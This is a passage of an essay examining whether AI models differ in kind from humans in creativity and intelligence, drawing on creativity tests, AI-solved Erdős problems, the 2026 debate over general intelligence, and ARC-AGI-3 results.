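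One problem is that the test measures only novelty, which is half of the standard definition of creativity. Nakajima and colleagues therefore designed a version in which the ten words must also be appropriate to a given word. For "unity", the words from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025) included "fragmentation", "harmony", "coalition" and "inclusion". The researchers first checked that a model's words were closer to the given word than random words would be, then scored how far apart the model's words were from one another.

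Every model passed the check, so random lists no longer set the standard. Smaller and faster models tended to score higher than larger ones, whose words were more appropriate but less varied. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and safe makes them more predictable, but say they haven't shown this. The scoring may also be part of the explanation, because a model only has to beat random words to pass and can score higher by producing words as far from the given word as the check allows.

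### Uses for a rope

Another test, the Alternate Uses Task, asks people to think of unusual uses for an ordinary object such as a rope or a brick. Huang and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 was more original than 151 people. The model produced as many ideas as it could, and the researchers then kept only as many as each person had given. In a study that limited the model's answers in advance, its advantage was only moderate.

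People's scores also depend on the conditions. In a well-known comparison by Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini, participants had only thirty seconds for each object, which is a severe limit for someone who has to type but hardly affects a chatbot. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, gave half of their participants two minutes and told them that the number of ideas mattered as well as their quality. As their title indicates, these changes helped people keep up.

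In *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, Qiu and Hu (2025) compared people and models on chains of twenty words in which each word suggests the next. The twenty models that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in May 2025 did about as well as a representative group of American adults, but professional actors did better than both. The people also made more varied connections, for example through the sounds of words. Qiu and Hu suggest that the actors were often drawing on personal experience.

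The best people did better than the models in several of these studies. That doesn't show a difference in kind, since the actors also did better than ordinary adults, who have human creativity too. The models' scores fall somewhere in the human range, which suggests a difference of degree if the tests measure the same thing in people and models. The random lists give us reason to doubt that they do. The results are also out of date as a guide to what models can do, since the newest model tested was released in 2025.

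### Stories and readers

A story has to hold together over a much greater length. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write haikus and film synopses, and used a program to measure how widely the ideas in each text ranged. Texts by people scored higher. The measure misses a good deal, though, because a novel idea can be expressed in closely related words. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also mention an earlier study, from 2024, in which Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues used a set of pass-or-fail tests of creative writing. Stories by language models passed between a tenth and a third as often as stories by professional writers.

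A year later, Chakrabarty, Jane Ginsburg and Paramveer Dhillon had leading chatbots and graduates of creative writing programmes imitate well-known authors. They then asked readers which passages they preferred, without telling them who or what had written each one. When the chatbots worked only from instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages, while other readers were divided. After the researchers trained a version of ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred its passages for both quality and likeness to the author.

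Extra training reversed the experts' preference, as we would expect if the gap was one of degree. But the task was imitation, so both the graduates and the machine were exploring styles that other authors had already invented. The study shows that a model can write well in someone else's style, but leaves open whether it could develop a new one that other writers would want to imitate.

### The same answer again

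A model may give an original answer but then repeat it to many people. GPT-4 used the word "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word among the 100,000 people, "car", appeared in only 1.4% of their lists.

The comparison is a little unfair because a model starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Its 500 lists resemble the work of one person who takes the test 500 times and forgets each attempt, and that person might also say "elephant" often. Making GPT-4's word choices more random reduced the repetition too. But the unfairness matters less once millions of people consult the same model. If it gives a thousand couples the same joke for a wedding speech, people who go to many weddings will have heard it before, even though it is new to each couple.

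Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett reported in 2025 that models differ less from each other than people do. In *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026) gave the Alternate Uses Task to ChatGPT-4o, a model from 2024, and to 81 psychology students. The model's scores varied less than the students' scores and clustered around the students' average. It produced neither the dull answers of the least original students nor the best answers of the most original ones.

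The similarity of models' outputs is a good reason to worry about culture if everyone uses the same few models. It is weaker evidence that machine originality differs in kind from human originality, because a model can repeat itself across a thousand conversations and still produce something new in one of them.

### A disproof that mathematicians admired

If you draw dots on a sheet of paper, some pairs may be exactly one centimetre apart. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured in the 1940s that the number of these pairs can grow only slightly faster than the number of dots, however you arrange them. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture.

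A person had posed the question, but according to OpenAI the model found the answer on its own. The company showed the result to several mathematicians before announcing it. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, called it "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced by itself that he found exciting for its own sake, not just as a sign of things to come. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture, was also impressed. One of his colleagues spoke of "original ingenious ideas".

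OpenAI chose the mathematicians and published their reactions, so they are not a random sample. But they were judging a proof that anyone could read, and they would have risked their reputations by praising a bad one. Other researchers later translated the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The original is 18 pages long and the Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the original could cite.

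Relying on that earlier result does not count against the model. Human mathematicians build on deep theorems all the time, and we admire them for seeing that a theorem about one thing will help with another. If we would call the model's ideas ingenious had a person come up with them, someone who denies that they are original must base that denial on something other than the ideas.

### Sixty-eight open problems

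One celebrated success doesn't tell us how often a model would succeed, particularly when a company decides what to announce. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a fairer trial by Epoch AI, an organisation that measures progress in AI. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered difficult and interesting from the 652 then unsolved. If a person had solved any of them, the solution would have deserved a paper in a leading journal.

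Epoch gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The models had no internet access but could search an offline collection of papers. They had to write their proofs in Lean, and a program checked them. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved two of the 68 problems. The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

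Epoch then made further attempts with Astra and larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems. One was the first problem on Bloom's list, which concerns sets of whole numbers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, in which no two different selections add up to the same total. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in any such set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2 to the power *n*. Astra disproved this in two of its four attempts. It solved two other problems every time it tried, but all 172 attempts at the remaining problems failed.

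In this trial we know unusually well who did what. Erdős posed or studied the problems, Bloom selected them, Astra found the solutions and a computer checked them. Nobody had solved any of the 68 problems before the models finished their training, so Astra could not have memorised the answers. The computer's check establishes that a proof is correct, but not whether it contains a striking new idea or a laborious application of old ones. Epoch said that mathematicians would need time to study the solutions.

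Five out of 68 is a small share, but we have little to compare it with. The problems were chosen from those mathematicians had failed to solve. The number solved had risen to 17 by October 29, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### Borrowed ideas

Before that release, OpenAI had published ten results that it credited to an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each one resolves or makes substantial progress on a long-standing open problem. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's explanation that humans worked with the model to turn its arguments into manuscripts.

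OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main result of the problems for at least a decade. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them. Mathematicians normally use other people's ideas, and failing to credit them is a fault in humans too. But the complaint reduces how much of those two results we can count as the model's own, and only someone who knew the recent literature could have noticed the borrowing.

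A more serious dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. OpenAI said in September that an unreleased model had produced a solution in about 88 hours. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, accused OpenAI of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denies the accusation.

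If the two mathematicians are right, people supplied the promising approach and the model did the enormous labour of carrying it out. If OpenAI is right, the model may have found the approach as well. The proof would look the same in either case, and checking it in Lean would not show who found the approach. This is a practical version of the problem with Helen's poem, whose text doesn't show where it came from.

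Disputes like this may become harder to avoid. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off "a massive amount of AI-powered effort" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He fears that researchers will stop sharing promising ideas. That would also make it harder to find out later which ideas a model came up with by itself.

### The 722 manuscripts

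On October 6, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it thought significant. It did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained. Bloom's problems are a useful exception to OpenAI's selection, since he had picked them out before the release.

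The checking was uneven. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had Lean proofs for 300 of the main results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew the three for errors. A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Three withdrawals out of 722 is not many, but mathematicians had barely begun to read the rest. An independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release has not endorsed the findings.

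Some of the manuscripts are also hard to understand. The Information Age article quotes a senior colleague of its writer, who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". We can't judge hundreds of papers by one, but other mathematicians have raised the same concern. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports doubts about whether the solutions are clear enough for others to follow and build on.

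Obscurity matters to originality because much of a new proof's value depends on what other people can do with it. A proof can be correct and historically new without giving anyone a new way to think. The obscurity is a defect in the manuscripts, though, and we don't yet know whether it extends to the ideas in them. Human proofs can also be nearly unreadable at first, and other mathematicians sometimes spend years finding the idea inside. OpenAI says the work on Erdős's dots has already inspired further research. The company has an interest in saying so, but mathematicians can confirm or reject the claim as they publish their own work.

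### Solving problems and finding them

The strongest of these results are exploratory in Boden's sense. Somebody had already stated the problem, and the model found a proof or a counterexample within the existing rules of mathematics. Gowers and Litt were praising a solution, not a new branch of mathematics. Huang and colleagues rated models' exploratory ability low, based on research published before July 2026. That now looks too pessimistic, at least for mathematics, but their doubt about transformational creativity still has some merit.

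People also posed the problems in every case. Mathematicians spend much of their time deciding what is worth asking, and a good question can be a greater achievement than the answer. Erdős is famous partly for problems he never solved. If models could only ever answer other people's questions, that would be an important limit on their originality.

It is too early to conclude that AI models could not do more than they have so far. Developers can train a model to prove a given statement because a computer can check the proof, but no program can predict whether a new concept will still interest mathematicians in twenty years. Models may therefore be worse at finding good questions because nobody has found an efficient way to train them for it, in which case the gap would be one of degree. Or they may lack something that no training could supply, which would make it a difference in kind. Their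 results so far fit either explanation.

Better evidence would come from asking a model to propose its own problems and definitions, mixing them with proposals by people, and letting mathematicians choose which to work on without knowing which came from the model. Even then, the answer might take a long time. In 1829 Nikolai Lobachevsky published a geometry without Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, and most mathematicians ignored it until after his death.

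## Whether a difference in kind keeps AI from being smarter than people

Whether a difference in kind keeps AI from being smarter than people depends on what "smarter" means. Suppose no training could teach models to ask good mathematical questions. People could then do something that machines can't, and someone who accepts the argument about meaning and creation would conclude that AI cannot be smarter than people. But a machine without that ability can still be better than people at other tasks, as a pocket calculator is at long division.

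### Four meanings of "smarter"

"Smarter" often means getting better results. One doctor is smarter than another in this sense if she diagnoses more patients correctly. AI could be smarter than people by this measure even if it differs from them in kind, because we can count correct diagnoses without knowing how anyone reached them. A crane lifts more than a weightlifter although it has no muscles. The exceptions are tasks where the result depends on who does it. For example, no model can give a better first-hand account of Helen's mornings than Helen can.

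People also call someone smart for being good at many different things. A difference in kind might put whole areas of work out of a machine's reach, such as work that requires a body or a life shared with other people. The machine could still be good at more things than any one person, since few people master more than one or two professions.

The computer scientist François Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently someone turns experience into new skills. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports his 2019 argument that test results measure skill, and that developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data. If one player learns an unfamiliar card game in three hands and another needs thirty, the faster learner is smarter in Chollet's sense, even if they end up equally good. A machine might learn in a way quite unlike ours and still need less experience, so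 to judge which is smarter, we have to measure how much experience each needs, whether or not they differ in kind.

Finally, "smarter" can mean understanding things more deeply. In this sense, a difference in kind could keep AI from being smarter than people. If nobody can fully understand grief without having grieved, a system that has never lost anyone will always understand it less well than Helen does. But understanding prime numbers doesn't require any particular life experience, so a machine could understand number theory better than any person and still understand grief less well.

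According to premise (5), an AI must create out of meaning and intention to be smarter than people. If being smarter means getting better results, the premise is false in chess, where programs beat the world champion whether or not they mean anything by their moves. The premise is most plausible if being smarter means understanding better, and then only for subjects that one can't understand without living a life like ours.

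### The claim that general intelligence is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models already have general intelligence. The group consists of two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist. They informally define a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. This definition is mainly about breadth, though they also require depth, by which they mean doing well within each field.

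Erika Johnson, who summarised their argument for the University of California, says they reject several requirements as too strict. They argue that a machine doesn't have to be perfect or able to do everything, since no person is, and that it doesn't have to think as people do or outdo them. They then arrange the evidence in tiers. The lowest requires adequate conversation, the next requires gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They say the best models have reached the first two tiers. In a March 2025 conversation test, for example, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans.

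Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that AI is smarter than people. They claim only that models have general intelligence to the extent that individual people do.

Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, objects that claims that AGI has arrived confuse high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, with flexibility in the real world. *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, the preprint of a reply that he and two colleagues published in *Nature*, makes the same complaint about people who are impressed by correct solutions to open mathematical problems. The warning about benchmarks is fair. Even a correct proof is little evidence of whether the model could run a school kitchen when the oven breaks. Success at varied, unfamiliar work over long periods would be better evidence of breadth.

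### An oracle that waits for questions

Other critics say that general intelligence requires autonomy. In the passages in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Chen and colleagues admit that models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted. But they compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that answers accurately but speaks only when asked. They say such an oracle would still count as intelligent. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, not for intelligence.

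Will Conner, who commented on the article, wanted much more argument than this. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in response to new situations and adapt as it pursues them. A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) reasoned that nobody has specified the task in an unfamiliar situation, so someone must work out what is worth doing. If the user does that, the general intelligence is the user's and the system is only a versatile tool. The commenter also said the comparison with the Oracle fails anyway, because people believed the Oracle had a divine purpose and merely chose to wait for questions.

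Chen and colleagues can drop the god from their example and keep the accurate answers. The point about unfamiliar situations is better, but it confuses the intelligence needed to choose goals with the drive to pursue them. A system can have the first without the second. Suppose shipwreck survivors ask an oracle what to do first, and it tells them to find fresh water before they build a shelter, and explains why. The oracle has worked out what is worth doing, though it doesn't want the water and would have stayed silent if nobody had asked.

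The line between an oracle and an agent is also not very sharp. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a system could in theory have great cognitive ability and no goals of its own, but an oracle in a persistent world is already an agent whose actions are pieces of text. Each answer changes what the people who consult it do, and so what they ask next. A lack of autonomy limits what a system gets done by itself, but it is a poor reason to deny that the system is smart.

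### The look-up table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would converse well without being intelligent at all. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Each time you type something, the machine finds a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line, so any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

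In a comment on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses such a table to argue against the definition that Chen and colleagues start from. He says that if a system could do almost all human cognitive tasks by looking up the answers, then doing those tasks can't be what makes something intelligent.

Nobody could build the table. Suppose there are only 1,000 sensible things to type at each turn. A conversation of 30 turns could then go in 1,000³⁰ ways, which is 10⁹⁰, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin agrees that the table is impossibly large but thinks this doesn't matter, because the example is about what is possible in principle. He also takes language models as proof that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being so big.

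He is right that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But a system's size matters when we treat its answers as evidence of intelligence. A system too small to store its answers has to work them out, using regularities that many cases share, as EQUATION did with falling objects. That is at least part of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. GPT-6 Astra can't have looked up solutions to problems that nobody had solved. Maudlin can't use models as proof that a small system can do this without intelligence, because whether models are intelligent is the question in dispute.

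The table could also be smarter than people in one sense, even though it would understand and learn nothing. It would get better results than people do if its programmers had filled it with better answers than any living person could give.

### How an answer came about

Maudlin's other objection is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people's intelligence by what they do, without looking inside their heads, and should judge machines the same way. Maudlin replies that we also know that other people have human brains, and often that they aren't consulting a phone. He compares this to judging whether a piece of fruit grew on a plant. A quick look is enough in a grocery store, but not if you know that people have been working hard to make convincing fakes. He would credit a silicon-based alien with intelligence more readily than a machine, because the alien would presumably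 have evolved somewhat as we did.

This is sound reasoning about evidence, and it explains why people's long record of telling minds from mindless things counts for less now that chatbots exist. But learning that a pear came out of a factory settles whether it was grown because "grown" describes where something came from. Whether the pear is nourishing is a separate question, which a chemist could answer by analysing it. Maudlin would need to show that intelligence is more like being grown than like being nourishing, and the alien example suggests he doesn't think human origins are essential.

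His principle also requires us to use all the evidence, including what researchers find inside models. Finding a store of ready-made replies would count against intelligence. The finding that a model had a rhyme word ready before it began the line counts a little in favour. Another commenter asked Maudlin whether any output could be good enough to persuade him by itself, and he said no. That answer is consistent with his argument, but it leaves open whether output could persuade him when combined with such findings from inside the model.

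In *AI and the human mind*, a letter *Nature* published in reply to Chen and colleagues, Vannacci (2026) argues that the human mind is a black box but language models are not, whereas Chen and colleagues treat both as black boxes. We don't fully understand how the mind works, so we have no other explanation of human behaviour to put in place of intelligence. Engineers built language models, however, and we know they work by statistically optimised prediction of tokens. He thinks this explains what they do without appealing to understanding. In his view, to establish general intelligence in a machine, we would need evidence that its known mechanism cannot fully account for its behaviour.

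Like "just a next-word predictor", though, this describes the training task without explaining any particular answer. Leon Bergen, the linguist among the four, says of these systems that "we do not understand why we were successful". And no system that we completely understood could pass Vannacci's test. If neuroscientists fully explained how a grandmaster's neurons produce her moves, nobody would conclude that she had never been intelligent. Vannacci can answer that we got the concept of intelligence from people, so people are bound to fit it. That is reasonable, but then the distinction between models and people no longer depends on our knowing how models work.

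### Whether imitation sets a ceiling

A different argument is that a language model learns to reproduce what people write, so it can at best equal them. One commenter at Leiter Reports held that models are good at interpolation, which means filling the gaps between known examples, but break down at extrapolation, which means going beyond them. The commenter gave original proofs as an example of something we had no reason to expect from models. Three months later, OpenAI announced the disproof of Erdős's conjecture about dots.

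Someone else in the discussion pointed out that the distinction is very hard to apply, because text varies in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the training examples in some respect. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) argues that models do extrapolate from their training data, in a direction set by the prompt, and that this extrapolation produces both their successes and, when it goes wrong, their fluent falsehoods.

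Even a system that did nothing except imitate could beat the people it imitates, by pooling them. Suppose that three judges each give the right answer 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They vote. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways because any one of them may be the judge who is wrong:

All three right: 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343

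Exactly two right: 3 × (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.441

Majority right: 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If three judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such judges, it is right about 92% of the time. The gain disappears if the judges learned from the same faulty textbook and always go wrong together. Voting makes things worse if each judge is right only 40% of the time, since the majority of three is then right only 35.2% of the time.

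Edwin Zhang and colleagues found this effect in 2024 in a model trained on online chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000. The model played at a level of about 1,500, but only when the researchers had it stick closely to the moves it gave the highest probability. Weak players blunder in different ways, so the most likely move is roughly the one they would choose by majority vote. When the training games came from players rated up to 1,500, the model didn't clearly surpass them, perhaps because those games were less varied. The result is modest compared with what models have done since, but it shows the effect of pooling by itself.

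Unlike voting, training on tasks with checkable answers can produce an answer that none of the judges would give. A model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and a program checks the results. The training algorithm then makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Suppose a model gets a certain kind of step right once in 50 attempts, and training raises this to 30 in 50. A problem that needs two such steps used to take the model about 2,500 attempts. It now succeeds more than a third of the time, so training can continue on problems of that kind. Nothing in this procedure compares the model with a person, so human ability sets no ceiling. The procedure does need at least an occasional success and a reliable check, and no program can check, for example, whether a eulogy does justice to the person who died.

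The philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs the blog, raised a better worry, about what people never write down. He says judges sometimes decide cases because of their political preferences or their views on economic policy, but give only legal reasons in their published opinions. According to him, law professors find that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because the models learn from the published opinions, which leave out the judges' other reasons.

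This could well make models worse than experienced lawyers at predicting appeals. One commenter replied that it shows ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. The ignorance may also be incomplete, because the opinions record who won. If employers keep winning cases that they should have lost under the stated doctrine, an attentive reader will suspect another reason. Having to predict the decisions would push a model to learn the same pattern.

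### Games without instructions

Chen and colleagues also respond to the complaint that a model needs far more data than a child does. They say that a chess master who took ten years to become one plays just as well as a master who took a single year. That is true, and it is a good answer if "smarter" refers to results. But if the two masters took up a game new to both, most of us would bet on the one who needed only a year, because that master seems to have more intelligence in Chollet's sense.

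Chollet co-founded ARC Prize, an organisation that tries to measure it. Its test ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to find out by acting what the rules are and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people try each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the human baseline. The score for each level is

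(baseline player's actions / AI's actions)²

up to a maximum of 1. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline player took 10 therefore gets 1%. When the test came out, the best of the leading models scored 0.37%.

Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, according to the organisation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the games, and this one lets the model carry forward the notes it selects. With another harness, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize also reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels.

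People can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, because the baseline player did better than most. Someone who finished every level but took 26% more actions than the baseline player would score about 63%. So Astra's 62.7% doesn't show that it failed at a third of the games, or that an average person would have beaten it.

Which of Astra's scores to use is also debatable. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses built for this test but accepts general settings open to every customer. The Standard score is better for comparing models with each other, since they all get the same set-up. There is a case for using the higher score to compare a model with people, because human players don't lose their train of thought after each move.

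A good score may also reflect practice at this sort of puzzle. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised this possibility about Claude Opus 5, which had reached 30.2% by July. Anthropic developed that model after the test's format became public. On a private set of puzzle games, it improved on its predecessor far less, and it did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra is newer still, so the same doubt applies to it.

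The scoring also counts only actions. It leaves out everything the model had read beforehand and the computation it used, although the Standard run cost about $26,000. A commenter at Leiter Reports likened this kind of comparison to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and declaring that we have achieved flight. But people also bring a childhood and a long evolutionary history to the games, and nobody knows how many words of text those are equivalent to. In the more favourable set-up, Astra learned these games in about as few moves as good human players, but whether it learns more efficiently than people overall depends on which resources we count.

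### When the two share no scale

OpenAI was puzzled when an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out that the model had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. As the title indicates, part of the weakness lay in the set-up. Still, we would be surprised to meet a person who could solve such a problem but couldn't get past the first level of a puzzle game.

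Human abilities tend to go together. People who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on arithmetic and puzzles, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. This makes "Anna is smarter than Ben" a rough but useful comparison. If a machine's abilities don't go together in the same way, we can infer much less about its other abilities from its brilliance at proofs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and reject the idea that it advances along a single line towards us and then past us. *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities", so that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another.

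Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people may not be very general themselves. We are good at the tasks human life involves, and we tend to draw our lists of cognitive tasks from those. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more formally that a system is general only relative to some range of tasks, and that success on one range doesn't necessarily carry over to another.

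A made-up example shows how much depends on the choice of tasks. Suppose that a machine and a person get these marks out of 100:

| | Proving theorems | Translating contracts | Calming a frightened child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 95 | 90 | 40 |
| Person | 60 | 50 | 90 |

If each task counts equally, the machine averages 75 and the person about 67. If calming the child counts for half and the others for a quarter each, the person wins 72.5 to 66.25. The marks don't determine the weights. A translation agency and a nursery would choose different ones, and neither would be wrong.

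If human and machine intelligence share no overall scale, then AI can't be smarter than people, but people can't be smarter than AI either. This is not what people have in mind when they say that AI will never be smarter than us. To put people ahead, someone who thinks the two differ in kind would have to argue that the things only people can do matter most. That may be right when a frightened child needs comfort, but it is hard to defend when a company needs a contract in Japanese by morning.

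Comparisons on particular tasks don't need an overall scale. A train and a horse differ in kind, and we can still time them over a mile. When Astra solves a problem that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, it has done better than they did on that problem. If a nurse can see from the way a patient is lying that something is wrong, and a model shown the same scene can't, she is better at that task. If machines did better at every task people cared about, we wouldn't need to agree on how to weight the tasks, because machines would come out ahead under any weighting.

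*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) holds that this could not happen, because artificial general intelligence is impossible. Part of the essay attacks a popular argument for the opposite view: brains are physical systems, computers can compute whatever physical systems do, and so a computer could in principle do anything a brain does. If the attack succeeds, we have one less reason to expect machines to match people at everything. But Astra's proofs would still be correct, and Astra would still have found them before the mathematicians who had tried those problems.
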